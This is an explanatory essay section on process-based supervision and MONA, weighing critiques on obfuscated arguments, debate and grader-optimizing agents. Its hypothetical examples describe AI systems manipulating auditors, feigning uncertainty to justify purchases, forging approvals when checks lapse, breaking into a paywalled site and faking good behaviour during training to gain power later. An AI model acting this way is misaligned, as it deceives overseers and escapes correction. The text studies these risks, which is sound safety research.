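Every kind of approval in the last section comes from a judge who can be wrong about a step. Critics of process supervision think the original problem therefore remains, because the policy will learn which steps fool the judge instead of which results do. They also think that a judge good enough to guide a capable system step by step would have to do much of the work itself.

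### A step is the result of a process too

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* promises "direct supervision of reasoning steps". In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes imagines applying this to an AI trying to find a cheaper way to make lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The AI thinks for a while, prints a proposed step, carries it out, and thinks again. Each printout is the outcome of thinking that nobody saw, even though the printouts together look like a process people can follow. Byrnes therefore calls the label "process-based" "almost a shell game".

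On this view, the overseers have the same job as before on a smaller scale. They see a finished paragraph or email and have to work out whether it is as good as it looks. A capable system can fit a lot of persuasion into a paragraph. And overseers who approve one paragraph at a time can miss a fault in how the paragraphs fit together, like the two budget lines that both counted the same donation.

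Training then selects for whatever the overseers miss. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* explains that a misrepresentation may start as an accident. Training discourages it when raters catch it and reinforces it when they don't, so the misrepresentations become harder to catch over time. If raters recognize nine kinds of exaggeration out of ten, the model may end up relying on the tenth.

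Byrnes expects the same change in the explanations that accompany proposals. They would start as reasons why a step is worth taking, then grow more elaborate and gradually become manipulation, or outright disinformation where the auditors can't check the facts. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that single-step hacks can become more likely if an agent is allowed to argue for its action before the overseer scores it.

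The thinking before a proposal can also do harm. In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, a page of Karnofsky's forum comments, Byrnes gives an example in which the lidar AI can browse the internet freely while it thinks. It breaks into a website, reads a paywalled textbook on cutting manufacturing costs, and uses it to propose a better first step. The auditors like the proposal, so training reinforces the break-in along with it. Karnofsky replied that developers could bar the AI from using browsers and other tools while it generates the alternative steps that auditors choose between, but leave its other actions unrestricted. Byrnes's own version of the method is stricter and cuts the AI off from the outside world whenever it is thinking. Both versions protect against this harm only if the AI doesn't act on the world during the thinking that training reinforces.

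### What an AI can gain from one audit

Karnofsky accepts that training on audits will reward steps that look better than they are, but doubts that this is very dangerous. The auditors rate each step without knowing how it turned out, so training never favors a harmful action because it worked. Karnofsky describes only a hope that an AI may not learn dangerous behavior if training doesn't specifically reinforce it.

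Suppose the club has an agent that writes to possible donors. If its reward is the money donated, it may discover that veiled threats work, and training will reinforce the threats even if nobody at the club knows about them. If its reward is instead the treasurer's opinion of each letter before it goes out, it may learn to flatter the treasurer or exaggerate a letter's merits. But in this second case it gains nothing from frightening donors, or from acquiring money or influence that might help it later.

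Byrnes largely accepts this reply. An AI might do something slightly power-seeking without anyone noticing, get a better result, and become bolder as training reinforces the behavior. Byrnes agrees that step audits solve this problem, and that manipulating an auditor into giving a high score is much less bad than manipulating one into helping the AI escape, but worries that skill at the first kind of manipulation could carry over to other kinds.

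The reply is about AI systems getting out of control, and it is less reassuring about ordinary harm. Someone carries out the approved steps, so a misleading safety plan for a chemical plant could kill people even if the AI that wrote it was optimizing only for a high score. How much the relocation matters therefore depends on how much harm a single approved step can do.

A related risk is that a model trained against a monitor that reads its reasoning may learn to hide its misbehavior. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic.

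### Arguments with no step to fault

Overseers who reject every step they can find fault with may still accept a false conclusion. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports on experiments with debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judges. People played the debaters and broke their arguments into smaller and smaller claims until the judge could settle one of them. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

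Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so it must have smaller prime factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these last two claims is false, but anyone who could always tell which could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range.

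The debater can also split the range that contains the smaller factor into a million parts and claim, for each part, that the factor is not there. Only one of these claims is false, so a judge who checks a few at random will almost certainly miss it.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, since the honest side could explain that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. But they could build similar arguments for every physics question they were studying. The debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues for that claim, uses it as a premise, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has plenty of plausible but false premises to build on.

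Sound arguments can look just like this. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments, each of which had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it.

This is a problem for step scores too. Suppose a judge gives each of an argument's 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true and multiplies these probabilities to score the argument, as OpenAI's PRM did with the lines of a solution. The score is 37%. If the judge can't tell which claim is false, an argument with one fatal error gets the same score as a sound one, so any pass mark accepts both or rejects both.

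MONA at least doesn't reward a policy for building such an argument across several steps, because no claim gets credit for the conclusion it later supports. But the step that states the conclusion can still get high approval because of the earlier claims. If the whole argument fits within one step, MONA makes no difference.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a form of debate that reduces the problem. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then has to challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low. The estimator therefore doesn't have to locate the flaw in a bad argument. It can give the doubtful claims low probabilities, and it wins if the prover can't show that any particular probability is wrong.

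They prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The 1,000-claim argument is very unstable. If the claims are independent, lowering each claim's probability from 99.9% to 99.5% reduces the score from 37% to less than 1%. The method would reject such an argument even if it were sound.

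Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, and think people should distrust arguments that depend so precisely on many uncertain judgments. An early version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors found and fixed the error. The corrected theorem describes what ideal debaters could do, so it does not show whether training would produce debaters who play this way.

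### Short-sighted training and the agent's own aims

Karnofsky's reply addresses what training rewards, but an agent may come to want something else. In 2020 an alignment researcher argued that short-sighted training gives little reason to expect a short-sighted agent. If overseers rate steps by their long-term usefulness, an agent can predict the ratings by thinking about the long term, which ordinary reinforcement learning also encourages.

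The argument has a mathematical part. Let M(s, a) be the approval for taking step a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max_{a′} M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the steps available in s′. If ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the total of R, the long-run value of each step is exactly M, because the later rewards cancel the subtracted term. Suppose the purchasing agent gets an approval of 0.8 for asking for quotes, and the best step after that, which ends the task, gets 0.9. With no discount, asking for quotes earns 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 at once and 0.9 later, which adds up to 0.8. The same steps therefore come out best under both methods.

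The researcher noted that this holds only if the agent can't interfere with the scores. If it can tamper with the score at one later step, ordinary training teaches it to work toward that step, while short-sighted training doesn't reward it for getting there. In the discussion, another researcher agreed that short-sighted training needn't produce short-sighted thinking, but argued that it still helps, because small mistakes in a reward can encourage disastrous plans, whereas an overseer who sees an agent trying to seize power will usually disapprove of that step. The critic answered that a reward can also penalize power-seeking if the people who set it are equally good at noticing it.

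Byrnes explains how long-term preferences might arise. Auditors rate steps partly by what they expect to happen, so an AI can predict their ratings better if it forecasts the consequences of its proposals. A comment under *3 levels of threat obfuscation* adds that an AI ignoring such forecasts would probably predict audits less well. Training may therefore reinforce caring about the future, as long as this helps the AI score well now. Training would correct an AI that gave up approval now for something it wanted later. But the correction would come too late if the AI first faced that choice when it could do something irreversible.

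Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training to gain power later. Carlsmith argues that training a model for long-term goals makes this more likely, even if each training task is short. MONA's forecasts of future usefulness are meant to produce long-term planning of this kind.

How far these arguments apply depends on how much an AI can think within a step. Byrnes is more worried about an hour of private planning than about a single pass through a language model. Byrnes also assumed an AI that learns mainly by reinforcement, somewhat as a brain does, and warned that the conclusions might not extend to language models. Karnofsky thinks approving steps is less likely to produce harmful goals than rewarding unintended results.

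An agent trained on approval could become a grader-optimizer, which aims only for a high evaluation. If it cares only about the rating of its current step, it will look for ways to fool the judge within that step but has no reason to prepare for later ones. If it cares about approval in general, it has a reason to gain control over its overseers. The agent might instead care about honest purchases or sound designs and value approval only as a sign of them. All three kinds of agent could earn the same scores in training.

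Imperfect detection may favor models that seek approval. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that overseers who catch only some violations consistently reward not getting caught, but inconsistently reward following the rules.

To tell these agents apart, researchers would have to put them in situations where the agents' aims conflict. They could tell the purchasing agent, truthfully and for the first time, that its judge has stopped checking signatures. An agent that wants approval would then have a reason to forge one, while an agent that values honest purchases would not. The information has to be new, because an agent that encountered this blind spot in training might forge signatures out of habit. Researchers could also offer a step that scores slightly worse now but leads to a more lenient judge later. Only an agent that cares about future approval would have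 a reason to accept the lower score to get that judge.

Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, which varied only the applicant's nationality, shows how such tests could isolate a cause. Their experiments measured the agents' behavior, so they don't show which of these aims the agents had. Passing such a test would also be weaker evidence than failing it, since an agent might behave well because it recognized the test.

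### Finding the useful step

Byrnes's strongest complaint is that an AI that aimed only at the current audit wouldn't care what happened afterward. It would be like an employee who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end when they press Send, and that their boss will then judge whether the email seemed like a good idea. The world doesn't end, but the employee believes the same thing about the next email. Even a lazy employee cares about next week's meeting. If the AI didn't, only the auditor would want the project to succeed.

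Suppose such an AI is designing an airplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent question, but the auditor would have to understand metallurgy and much of the design to know. Byrnes argues that the audit must be able to pick the proposal out from 1,000 or 1,000,000 similar ones as the only one that moves the project forward, not just confirm that it is reasonable, since the AI isn't trying to do that itself.

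A yes-or-no answer can at most halve the number of candidate proposals, so finding one among a million takes about 20 answers. If the auditor's answers are right only 60% of the time, the information-theoretic minimum is nearly 700. If they are right half the time, no number of answers is enough. Training can therefore work despite frequent random mistakes, but not if the auditor has no idea which steps are useful.

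Byrnes's standard may be too strict for language models, because they have already learned from human text what questions engineers tend to ask. Auditors then only have to choose among a few sensible proposals, as in Karnofsky's version, where they compare several possible next steps. However, if auditors reward appearance over usefulness for long enough, the models could lose this knowledge.

Steps taken to gather information are especially hard to judge. In another of Byrnes's examples, the lidar AI says it is unsure about the legal limits on laser pulses and asks to buy the official safety standard for $225. It may already know the limits and be asking only because the request looks responsible. The auditors can check whether they are unsure, but not whether the AI is. Training can therefore reward a request for looking informative to an auditor, but not for resolving the AI's own confusion.

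MONA's credit rule allows a partial remedy. The overseers could first quiz the AI about laser limits, as a separate step, and score it only on whether its answers are right. Pretending not to know would lower that score, and the AI would get no credit for making the later purchase look necessary. The overseers would need their own copy of the standard to grade the quiz, so the remedy would be practical only for a sample of questions during training.

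Byrnes suspects that a powerful AI trained this way couldn't achieve anything significant, though the training might not have made the systems of 2023 less capable, and might even have improved them. Xu and colleagues found no loss of performance in their report-writing experiment, but their model had an outline to follow, whereas Byrnes is worried about projects where the AI has to work out the plan.

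### Move 37 and the theorems

Move 37 is the standard example of a useful step that no overseer would have approved. DeepMind's AlphaGo played it in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. It baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder, but after the game they recognized it as brilliant. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find such moves because it learns from who wins. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would find Move 37 with difficulty, if at all.

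The MONA paper points out that Go has a perfect measure of success. In other domains, a baffling strategy that earns a high reward may be brilliant, or it may be exploiting a mistake in the reward, and people can't always tell which. MONA gives up the brilliant strategies to avoid the exploits.

Two theorems show that this loss depends on the overseer. Let V\*(s) be the highest average total reward that any policy can earn from situation s onward. If the approval for a step is the average of V\* over the situations it may lead to, MONA chooses the step with the highest

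r(s, a) + average of V\*(next situation)

This is the standard condition for an optimal policy, so short-sighted training loses nothing when approval is ideal.

The other theorem is the guarantee from the last section that MONA can do at least as well as an expert, π. It replaces V\* with V_π, the average reward the expert would go on to earn. MONA then chooses the step that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. The expert's own step is always one of the options, so MONA's choice is at least as good by this measure, and a standard result extends this to the total reward. MONA can also do better than the expert, which even perfect imitation could not.

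Suppose the expert is the club's treasurer, whose usual purchases are worth 0.60. Getting a quote from a new supplier would raise this to 0.65 if the treasurer took over from there, so MONA approves it. Joining a wholesale buying group lowers the value by 0.05 at first, but would bring the final value to 0.90 if the club then ordered in bulk. The treasurer would never do that, so the expert's value for joining is only 0.55 and MONA rejects it, whereas ideal approval would give it 0.90. MONA would probably miss Move 37 for the same reason, since the move's value depended on consequences that human experts hadn't foreseen.

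Developers could get further by training again with the new agent as the expert. If placing a bulk order earns a high score at once, the new agent would place one whenever it was in the buying group. Joining would then be worth 0.90, and the next round of training would reward it. With exact values, enough rounds produce an optimal policy. But approval then depends on what the agent itself would do later, which Farquhar and colleagues rank among the least safe ways to set approval.

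"Optimal" again refers to measured reward. In the camera task, the policy with the highest measured reward is the one that hacks it, so ideal approval would teach MONA that hack. The theorem shows that MONA can be as capable as ordinary training, but only with approval that removes its safety advantage.

Both theorems also assume perfect training and exact approval in every situation. An overseer who could give ideal scores to Go moves could already play perfectly by choosing the move with the highest score. Exact expert values are less demanding, but errors can accumulate. If each score can be off by up to ε, the agent may choose a step up to 2ε worse than the expert's, and the total loss over T steps can reach 2εT. With errors of 0.01 over 50 steps, the loss can reach 1 point, the full reward for pushing a box into the hole. This is a worst case, and some agents in the camera task did well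 despite large random errors in their approval scores.

In the 2020 discussion, the defender of short-sighted training suggested using debate or similar methods to build an overseer more capable than the agent it trains. Such an overseer might have approved Move 37, but it would also have to deal with obfuscated arguments.

### Checking a step and judging its purpose

The size of a step affects both the risk of exploitation and how much work the overseer has to do. An overseer can easily check that a short email has the right address and makes no false claims. But whether the email is worth sending depends on the rest of the project, and the less a step contains, the more of that context the overseer has to supply. Byrnes thinks a proper audit could require the overseer to redo much of the project.

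If the step is a complete bolt specification, with reasons and test results, its purpose is much clearer. But a step that large also gives the AI more room to hide a flaw or mislead the reader, and more time to plan in private. In the exchange with Karnofsky, Byrnes complained that "step" could mean an amount of work that ends in something people can inspect, or an amount too small to contain any dangerous planning. For a capable AI, there may be no step size that meets both descriptions.

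Counting more of the later rewards doesn't always improve performance either. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead scores −91. They still expect that agents that look further ahead will usually be more capable.

If an overseer has to forecast far ahead to judge short steps, the forecasts themselves may become a way to manipulate the overseer. The 2020 critic imagined an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time, with no single paragraph long enough to manipulate anyone. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the AI plans to include propaganda, an overseer who predicts the text in enough detail will in effect read the propaganda, and may approve the opening because of it. A vaguer forecast would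 avoid this, but the overseer might then not see, for example, why a rocket designer needs a particular bolt months before using it. The critic concluded that forecasts good enough to train a competitive agent would probably be detailed enough to let the manipulation through.

That conclusion seems too strong. The rocket designer can explain the bolt when proposing it, and the overseer can check the explanation without predicting every later step. An overseer who foresees propaganda can also object to it. The critic replied that the overseer may not be able to tell whether the propaganda is part of what would make the book sell. Much depends on whether overseers can recognize a good plan from a rough outline. The MONA experiments didn't test this because their tasks were short or simple.
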